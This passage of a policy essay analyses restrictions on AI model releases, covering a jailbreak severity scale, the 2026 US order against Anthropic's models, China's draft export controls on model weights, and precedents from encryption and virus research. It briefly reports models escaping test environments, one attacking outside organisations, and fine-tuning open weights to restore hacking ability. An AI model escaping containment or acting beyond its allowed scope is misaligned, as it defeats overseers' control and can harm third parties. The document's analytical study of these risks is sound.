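Assessors add the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the total understates the danger, but may not lower it.

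Capability gain is close to marginal risk, and it depends on when the jailbreak is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have rated as serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This method is sensible for a single jailbreak, but like NTIA's test for open models, it misses increases in risk that build up over time.

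The jailbreak in Amazon's report would have rated 0 on the draft's scale, based on Anthropic's evidence. That rating probably would not have settled the dispute in June, because the scale measures what a jailbreak has already made possible, and officials were worried about what the next one might do. The draft also sets no level at which a government should intervene.

### Voluntary testing, with a licence in reserve

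When the administration sent the letter, it already had a procedure for new models, at least on paper. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or advance clearance for AI models.

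Under the framework, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough for many hacking tests, but it is too short for a laboratory trial like the one in Cambridge, which took eight weeks.

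Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new approach. The Commerce Department required a licence ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. When the dispute ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the executive order did not assign anyone to approve models.

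The order was also relevant to other developers. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not come forward.

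## Proposed limits on open weights, July to December 2026

The June order restricted hosted access and would probably not have covered published weights. Four months later, China proposed requiring a licence to send the weights of some large models abroad, while letting foreigners continue to use the same models through their developers' servers.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published the draft as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

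The public could comment until November 15, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. One part took effect on October 16 and requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register first, even for an export already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and concluded that Beijing wanted better data before deciding what to license. Registration is an easy way to collect evidence, but exporters have to judge for themselves whether the draft covers them. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean posting weights online. In late November, the law firm Akin thought the range of activities companies must register was still unsettled (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

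### What counts as a large model

The draft would require a licence for the "core technology" of a large model, which includes its weights, source code and design. The requirement would apply if the developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Biden's order and California's SB 53 also used the figure of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reported that no Chinese model released by October 20 had crossed it, and that the largest were at about a fifth of that level. Chinese companies are short of chips, and many save computing with a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. One Alibaba model has 2.4 trillion parameters but, judging by its name, uses only 95 billion of them per token. By the usual formula (6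 × parameters used × tokens), Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly 12 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A very capable Chinese model could therefore stay well under the limit.

If all parameters count, the limit covers that model, and ChinaTalk lists three others over two trillion, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But a developer could avoid the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The limit may also soon cover ordinary flagship models. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

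The ranking test does not go out of date as fixed numbers do, because the tenth-best model improves along with the rest. But it is much vaguer in other ways. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or "others", and the draft does not name the rankings that count. A model could need a licence because it is popular, even if it is mediocre, or apparently because it is among the safest in the world.

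The ranking test may also discourage developers from the cautious step of offering hosted access before they publish the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. In between, the model topped a major coding leaderboard, as Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* noted. Under the draft, a developer that offered hosted access first would have a ranking by the time it wanted to publish the weights, while one that posted them on the first day might not.

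None of these tests measures uplift. A small model trained on virology papers to help make a weapon would fall outside the first two tests, and outside the third unless a recognised ranking covered that skill. The draft would ban the export of certain techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but Akin's list of the draft's entries includes none for an AI model that teaches those techniques.

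The draft has separate entries for computer attacks, based on what the technology can do. It would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and disguises it from detection, if the technology meets set performance levels and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence. This distinction is more careful than the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which covered both attackers' and defenders' tools. But a general-purpose model may do both, and it isn't clear when its developer would have to treat it as an attack tool.

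Two further entries depend on training data. A model trained on what China calls "core data" could not leave the country, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence, with exceptions for public data and very small amounts. These entries protect Chinese information, so they could cover a model that would not help an attacker.

### An automatic licence for publishing

The commerce ministry explained the draft in a set of questions and answers, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Hosted access is exempt because a foreign customer who queries a hosted model receives an answer but no technology. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Washington had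 taken the opposite view of hosted access in June, but the Chinese reading is easier to defend.

Publishing weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry said companies would receive more or less as soon as they filed. Technology that is already public would need no licence. The draft would therefore restrict open weights very little if officials apply it as the ministry described. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), thought it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Officials would still know about a release before publication and could object. ChinaTalk pointed out that developers also have a reason to publish before the rules become final.

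The ministry argued mainly that terrorists or other hostile groups might obtain AI that writes malicious code and use it against critical systems. It said it had consulted research institutes and the main companies, but it did not estimate how much or how often the listed technologies would help an attacker.

Concern about misuse explains the catalogue's entries on attack tools better than it explains the tests for large models. ChinaTalk classed those tests as controls that mainly protect intellectual property. In recent years China has used the catalogue to control technologies that other countries need from it, such as methods for processing rare earths and making battery materials. The ministry promised to remove technologies once they were no longer advanced, which suggests an interest in keeping a lead. The promise could also reflect a crude test of marginal risk, since an outdated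 model usually adds little to what attackers already have.

### What developers changed

By mid-November several Chinese developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

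The draft probably influenced some of these decisions, but it can't explain all of the caution. Z.ai reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August, two months before the draft. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to withhold its flagship, because customers who cannot download a model have to pay to use it. Hosted access is exempt, so a company that doubted the promise of automatic licensing could avoid needing a licence by withholding the weights.

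Removing hacking material from the training data makes an open model harder to misuse than teaching it to refuse does, because the model has less hacking ability for users to recover. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, told Ding and Anderson that the method was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk. Someone with the weights can still train the model on hacking, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. The companies say they kept or improved the models' defensive skills. That claim is hard to judge without independent tests, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

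According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is stronger evidence that criminals find the model useful than a benchmark result would be. Like other cases of misuse, it doesn't show how much the model helped the hackers, and the number of countries doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did.

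How the hackers used the model matters a great deal for a decision about weights. If they downloaded it, only a restriction before publication could have stopped them. If they used DeepSeek's hosted service, a rule about weights would have made no difference, but the company could have closed their accounts.

Ding and Anderson also mention that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not attack anyone's website. The escape is evidence of weak safeguards in the model but poor evidence for treating open weights differently, since American models available only through their developers had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations that summer.

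### Washington's complaints about Chinese models

The United States had not restricted American or Chinese open weights by mid-November. Officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, mostly for reasons that had little to do with hackers.

One complaint, made in April by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, was that China was stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government might impose sanctions on Chinese companies found to have used distillation to steal from American developers. On July 27 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) opposed the threat and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Its reply is translated in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

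Even if the accusation is true, it shows how a developer obtained an ability, and a copied model is no more useful to an attacker than an equally good original. Copying does affect how well a restriction works, because if Chinese companies can reproduce much of an American model by querying it, keeping its weights secret delays them less. That is a reason to watch for suspicious customers of hosted models, but withholding the weights of open models would not help.

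Officials also worried about dependence. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, and American companies chose them because they were cheap and good enough. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of November 18, described a fear that Beijing was using them to make American businesses dependent. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese AI, such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

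Such a rule would not require proof that the models were dangerous, and it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals would not publish the notice. It might reduce dependence by embarrassing companies into switching. That dependence is also limited, since Beijing cannot switch off weights that Airbnb has already downloaded, though it could withhold the next version. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, read the October draft as a sign that Beijing wanted others to know it could do this. America's allies had discovered a similar weakness in June, when the order against Anthropic cut them off within hours.

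### Who would have to prove the danger

If American officials decided to restrict open weights, they could choose among several legal designs, which differ mainly in who has to produce the evidence.

| Design | Who must produce evidence | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for transfers before publication | The developer, once BIS has imposed the control | That officials should allow the transfer |
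| Licence to publish, with court safeguards | The government | Real harm that the restriction would reduce |
| Ban on publishing the most capable weights | The ban's supporters, then the government in court | That attackers could not soon get an equivalent |
| Release after an independent evaluation | The developer, through an outside tester | That uplift is below a set limit |

Export controls are best suited to transfers before publication, when a developer sends weights to a foreign partner or hosting company. BIS would not have to show that harm was probable, and judges could not normally review its evidence. But as under the Diffusion Rule, a developer could avoid the licence by posting the weights publicly, unless BIS made an exception for weights, as it did for gun files. A rule that stopped a developer from posting weights would be much closer to a prior restraint, and the government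 could no longer rely on the secrecy and deference that usually protect export decisions.

A licensing system for open weights could borrow the film-censorship test used in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, which would give officials a short deadline and put the burden of proof on the government. That test protects speech, and weights might not count as speech, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn anything from them. The counterargument is that source code won protection even though it also makes a machine do something, and that researchers publish weights to share their work.

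If a court treated weights like the code in Peter Junger's case, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. The government would probably have failed to show this for biological weapons in 2026, because the Cambridge laboratory trial was inconclusive. It would have a better case on computer attacks, because Epoch AI's researchers built Firefox attacks with an open model. But that model was already public, so officials would still have to show what the next one added. If a court instead required the near-certainty demanded in the Pentagon Papers case, even good evidence of uplift might not be enough.

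The deadline is also a problem, because a government that bears the burden of proof must allow the model's release if a laboratory trial has not finished in time.

A ban would face the same constitutional objection, and it might only delay attackers. Suppose attackers could use a new model for three years before defences caught up, and a ban delayed them by six months, about the measured lag between closed and open models. The ban would prevent roughly a sixth of the harm. With the earlier invented figures of $10 billion in harm and $200 million in lost benefit, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of real uplift was above 12%, compared with 4% for a restriction that prevented half the harm. Six months is a high estimate for an American ban, because the strongest open models have lately been Chinese, and stopping an American company from publishing a weaker model would prevent almost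 no harm.

China's draft could change that calculation, because each government's control would make the other's more effective. If Beijing refused licences for its best weights, for example, an American restriction would hold for longer. But neither government can count on this yet, given the promise of automatic licences.

Requiring an independent evaluation before release would put the burden on developers, who know the model best and can pay for the tests. For the evaluation to be useful for open weights, evaluators would have to alter the model as an attacker might and compare it with the best open model already available. The requirement might still violate the First Amendment, because a developer whose model failed could not publish it. The government could reduce that legal risk by requiring an evaluation only from companies that want federal contracts or funding, but a developer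 could then decline both and publish without an evaluation.

Congress or an agency would also have to choose the limit, and that choice could decide the result. Suppose the law required developers to show that a model multiplied a novice's chance of success on a laboratory task by less than 2.8, a level that Anthropic had once considered acceptable. The models in the Cambridge trial would have passed, with an upper estimate of 2.62. If the limit were 1.4, neither the developers nor the government could have shown whether the models were above or below it.

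## How far the earlier cases compare with model weights

The table lists the main disputes in order, including the laboratory one, where officials feared an accident more than misuse.

| Case | Claimed uplift or danger | Who supplied the evidence | Public? | Who bore the burden | Could anyone undo the release? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | A faster route to the bomb | Physicists on both sides | Partly | Government | No | Injunction, then publication that year |
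| Cryptography papers, 1977–81 | Foreign codes the NSA couldn't read | NSA, without examples | No | Government | No | Voluntary review |
| Encryption exports, 1991–2000 | Hidden messages | Agencies, industry, outside experts | Partly | Exporter | No | Most limits dropped |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | A method for making an airborne virus | Authors, virologists, security officials | Partly | Critics, by the final vote | No | Full publication |
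| Risky virus experiments, 2014–26 | A pandemic from an accident | Epidemiologists, virologists, consultants | Mostly | Researchers, increasingly | Funding yes, an escape no | Partial ban on funding |
| Intrusion software, 2013–21 | Spyware for repressive governments | Citizen Lab, leaks, industry | Mostly | Exporter | Only partly | Narrower rule |
| Printable gun files, 2013–21 | Guns for people who can't buy them | State Department, mostly by assertion | Little | Publisher | No | Licence for some files |
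| Open weights, 2024 | Help with weapons and hacking | Developers, researchers, commenters | Mostly | Government | No | No restriction |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Help with computer attacks | Amazon, Anthropic, officials | Little | Anthropic | Mostly | Order lifted after 18 days |
| China's draft, 2026 | Attack tools for hostile groups | Commerce ministry | Little | Developer | Weights no, hosted access mostly | Still a draft in early December |

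Fable 5 is the release that officials could most safely have left alone while they checked the evidence, and they acted within a day.

None of the older cases closely matches model weights, but they can still be useful comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons did not depend on the two technologies being alike. If a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI, it helps to know which difference between them is responsible.

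### What a delay of months is worth

Foreign encryption was often a full substitute for the American kind. A bank that could not buy 128-bit protection from Netscape could buy it from a firm in Ireland or Germany. Open models usually become substitutes for closed ones only after a delay, which most estimates put at about four to seven months for hacking. So while critics of encryption export controls could argue that foreigners already had the same technology, critics of restrictions on model weights can usually argue only that foreigners will have it soon. Whether that is reason enough to reject a restriction depends on what defenders can do in the meantime.

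Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who get it first repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. If attackers get an equivalent model six months later, they will find 250. If repairing half takes two years instead, as it might for hospital equipment, they will find about 840. If every flaw is equally harmful, the six-month delay prevents three-quarters of the harm in the first case and only a sixth in the second.

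A delay is probably worth less in biology, where the potential harm is greatest. Six months is a short time to develop a vaccine against an unknown virus and give it to everyone. A government might still use the time for something quicker, such as requiring more companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists sellers who don't screen orders among the weak points in current defences.

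Restrictions can also create a market for substitutes, as the encryption rules did for foreign security firms. After the June order against Anthropic, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to the legal and security site Lawfare. The advertisement shows that Sakana expects customers to care about that risk, but not that the model is as good as claimed.

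### Who gains from a release

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing something helps attackers more than defenders. It appeared after OpenAI withheld the full weights of GPT-2, an early text generator, for several months in 2019.

They ask two main questions about attackers. Would attackers have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other? And could attackers use it? The second depends on whether attackers would read and understand it, how much else they would need, and how easily they could turn defensive knowledge into an attack. They ask the same two questions about defenders, along with three more: how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

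The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. This zone may have been narrow for the bird flu papers, since some of the experts who met in Geneva thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out any details the journals removed.

Releasing model weights probably helps a wider range of groups than the earlier releases did, both more and less skilled. A free copy greatly helps groups that know how to train a model but can't afford to. A model may also give less skilled groups some of the expertise they need to use a published paper. For example, it can explain a virology paper written for trained readers and suggest why an experiment failed.

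It is uncertain how far down the zone extends. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, the models gave novices a modest benefit at most, and the Belfer Center says that laboratories, trained people and equipment are still real barriers, though they are weakening. Hacking is different because a model can write and run the attack itself, so the user needs to know less.

Hardware is a weaker barrier to using model weights than it looks, because an attacker can rent computing by the hour. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) says that someone who obtained the weights of a leading model would need the resources of a large corporation or a state, since these models usually need a data centre to run. However, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated attack with a leading open model cost $46.

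One of Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendations conflicts with the usual test of marginal risk. They want researchers to disregard the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This addresses the many small increases in risk that nobody approved, and it makes sense for a norm that most researchers might adopt. But a national regulator cannot apply its decision to foreign developers, so it has to consider what they are likely to release.

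### Whether defenders can use it too

Encryption directly protects whoever uses it. A bank that installs it is safer the same day, and the harm comes from protecting criminals too. Virus data and model weights help both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on how quickly defenders can turn them into protection.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps defenders in several fields. Publishing a software flaw often helps, at least after the maker has had some warning, because a programmer can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and there was no cheap remedy because the locks would have had to be changed building by building. Some viruses still have no vaccine, and the blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build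 a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks than the software, because it can exploit social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no company can issue a patch that stops people from trusting a familiar voice. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to monitor calls, and the software would flag some real voices as fake. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

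That was a reasonable view of fraud, but by 2026 the clearest evidence of danger concerned hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. The difficulty is getting the fixes to users in time, as Epoch AI's Firefox attacks showed.

The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as better science and cheaper products, as its authors acknowledge. Those benefits could make a release worth allowing even if it made misuse somewhat worse.

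### Weights change after release

Model weights can become more dangerous after release, because people can train them further and connect them to better tools. Researchers once changed a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and the model generated more than 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. By contrast, the text of a published paper doesn't change, and a cipher with a fixed key length gets weaker as computers get faster.

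Testing the version a developer publishes gives something like a lower limit on what the weights can do. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss raised that limit but could not establish an upper one. Once better open models are available, though, an attacker has little reason to improve an old one.

### What officials can measure

The greatest advantage today's regulators have over earlier ones is probably that a developer can run an uplift trial before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Officials in the 1990s could not have run a trial to measure how much intelligence the NSA would lose if they relaxed the encryption rules, because the loss depended on what millions of foreigners would choose to install and which of their messages mattered. Nor could anyone ethically test an airborne virus on people.

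A trial covers only part of the question, though. The number of people who would try to cause harm and the ways criminals would change their methods depend on behaviour after the release, as the loss of intelligence did.

Regulators have mostly relied on proxies instead, and the two main ones, key length and training compute, go out of date in opposite directions. A fixed 40-bit limit became stricter in practice as faster computers made keys of that length easier to break, whereas a fixed compute threshold becomes looser as better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year (a rate chosen for illustration), a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2026 would match one that had needed 8 × 10^26 in 2023. Growing budgets partly hide this loosening by pushing more models over the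 threshold, but a developer who wants to stay below it can still build a more capable model with each improvement in training methods.

A compute threshold is harder to keep up to date than a key-length limit. At the pace of progress that cryptographers assumed in 1996, officials could have kept a key-length limit up to date by adding two bits every three years, and exporters would have welcomed each increase. Officials would have to lower a compute threshold to keep it up to date, and each reduction would extend the rules to developers with smaller budgets, who would have good reason to object.

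### The argument from encryption

People who see encryption as the right precedent start from the fact that weights are software, which anyone can copy. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer calls encryption a cautionary tale and tells policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights. Motivated users got strong encryption despite the rules, which also lost American firms sales and weakened security at home. He thinks officials were also wrong to set national security against economic strength, because economic strength is part of national security.

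In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. CDT, a civil liberties group, adds that open models are likely to bring benefits similar to those of open-source software (2024). If this is right, restricting American weights would burden honest users, send customers to foreign developers, and delay attackers by a few months.

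The argument is strong against a restriction meant to stop a foreign intelligence service, but weaker against one meant to stop amateurs, because most of what an amateur gains from a release is ease of use. Vermeer himself thinks the export rules very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption worldwide. The rules failed to stop motivated users but had some success with everyone else. Whether they failed overall depends on whether the danger comes from a few determined groups or from thousands of casual hackers.

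Encryption helps criminals hide what they are doing without giving them the knowledge to commit new crimes, and Vermeer considers the security risks of its spread smaller than the risks people fear from AI. The worst case for encryption was a loss of intelligence and some failed investigations, so that precedent can't show how much risk to accept when the worst case is a pandemic.

The comparison with encryption software fits hosted models badly. Netscape offered its browser as a free download and could not keep the 128-bit version inside the United States, according to a history from the publisher Packt. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality either, but it could cut all of them off. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) treats the withdrawal of the June order as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available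 elsewhere. Cody may be right about the alternatives, but the order held until officials chose to lift it after a negotiation, and no copies of the model had leaked.

Daniel Bernstein's case is a less settled legal precedent than its reputation suggests. Lawfare observes that Silicon Valley still sees the case as foundational, although the appeals court withdrew its ruling. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the status of weights is unclear but would still build free-speech safeguards into any licensing system.

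### The argument from virus research

Some of the people who worked on the risks of virus research now apply the same methods to AI. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, adapts the US policy term for virus experiments that need special oversight. One co-author, Thomas Inglesby, had earlier estimated the risk of a laboratory pandemic with Marc Lipsitch.

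They look for the small part of a field that is truly dangerous and leave the rest alone. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a proposal, which Pannu helped write, to protect only a narrow set of biological data. The concern is data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because a model trained on such data could make a dangerous pathogen easier to design. Pannu said the worry was not about ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

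*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar for open weights in general, with the degree of openness depending on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks in context. As in virus research, the case for review before release is that a mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk, and no one could undo it. Defences against a new disease are slow, so publishing first and repairing the damage later is a much worse plan than it is for software.

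This argument is convincing for specialised biological models and the data behind them. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has nothing like a methods section for an editor to cut. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data, but as with hacking, someone with the weights can add public material back through further training. This is a good reason to protect a few datasets, but it gives little reason to expect the same method to work for everything else a model learns.

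The means of enforcement also differ. Biologists need laboratories, materials and usually grants, and officials can attach conditions to all of these. Someone who has downloaded a model needs none of them to run it. The 2026 American policy on virus research works mainly through federal funding, whereas the companies that build the largest models mostly spend their own money.

Vermeer thinks genetic engineering is a better guide than encryption for AI that is dangerous and easy to build. In the early 1970s, scientists who could combine DNA from different organisms voluntarily stopped some experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming them. Vermeer attributes this success to a small group of researchers who shared a view of the risks and kept to narrow technical questions. Later efforts to govern the editing of human embryos, which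 raised harder ethical questions and involved more people, went less well. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited in violation of Chinese rules, and leading scientists then disagreed about whether a moratorium would help. AI developers are also numerous and disagree about the dangers. Some of them signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause, but many of the signatories ignored it.

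Controls on biology can also hinder people trying to prevent an attack. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. The bird flu dispute is an awkward precedent for selective access, because the advisory board wanted to give the details only to people who needed them, but no agency would run the system. Hosted access comes closer to what the board wanted, since a health researcher can use a model while its developer keeps the weights and watches for misuse.

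### Which cases people remember

Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing the rules governing them as models for AI. Hatz searched for works that use the nuclear comparison. Both are sensible ways to examine popular arguments, but neither can show how often restrictions work.

The cases in the table have a similar problem, since most are known through lawsuits, leaks and public quarrels. The secrecy orders against George Davida and Carl Nicolai are famous because the inventors protested and won. More than 4,000 other orders were in force at about the same time, and hardly anyone has heard of them. Some may have kept something dangerous from a foreign army, and others may have kept harmless inventions secret for decades.

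When failed restrictions get more publicity than successful ones, most restrictions can seem to have failed even if most worked. Suppose that 60 of 100 restrictions worked and 40 failed. If historians write about half of the failures and one in 20 of the successes, readers will know of 20 failures and three successes, and will conclude that restrictions nearly always fail.

Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons may be the best example of a success that is hard to see. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. The hydrogen bomb article, by contrast, is a famous failure of secrecy. Controls on uranium, equipment and testing probably mattered much more than what magazines printed, as did alliances and cost, but nobody can say how many countries each of them stopped. A regulator who remembers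 only the article will underestimate what controls on physical things can do. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) applies a version of this to AI, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain.

Officials can also claim hidden successes for any restriction, including a bad one. The releases that went ahead are weak evidence too. The hydrogen bomb article, strong encryption and the two bird flu papers were all released without the disasters that officials feared. If each of these four releases had carried a 50% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a one in 16 chance of avoiding disaster in all of them. The true chances of disaster were surely much lower, but four cases are too few to establish that.

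People also choose precedents that suit the policy they already want. According to Lawfare, seven senators who wanted the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models cited the removal of Huawei equipment from American telephone networks. That comparison may be useful for judging dependence on a rival, but it has little to do with how much a model helps an attacker.

A fairer sample would start from a complete list, such as every secrecy order imposed in one year or every export licence refused, and trace what the people denied the item did next, but officials keep most of those records confidential.
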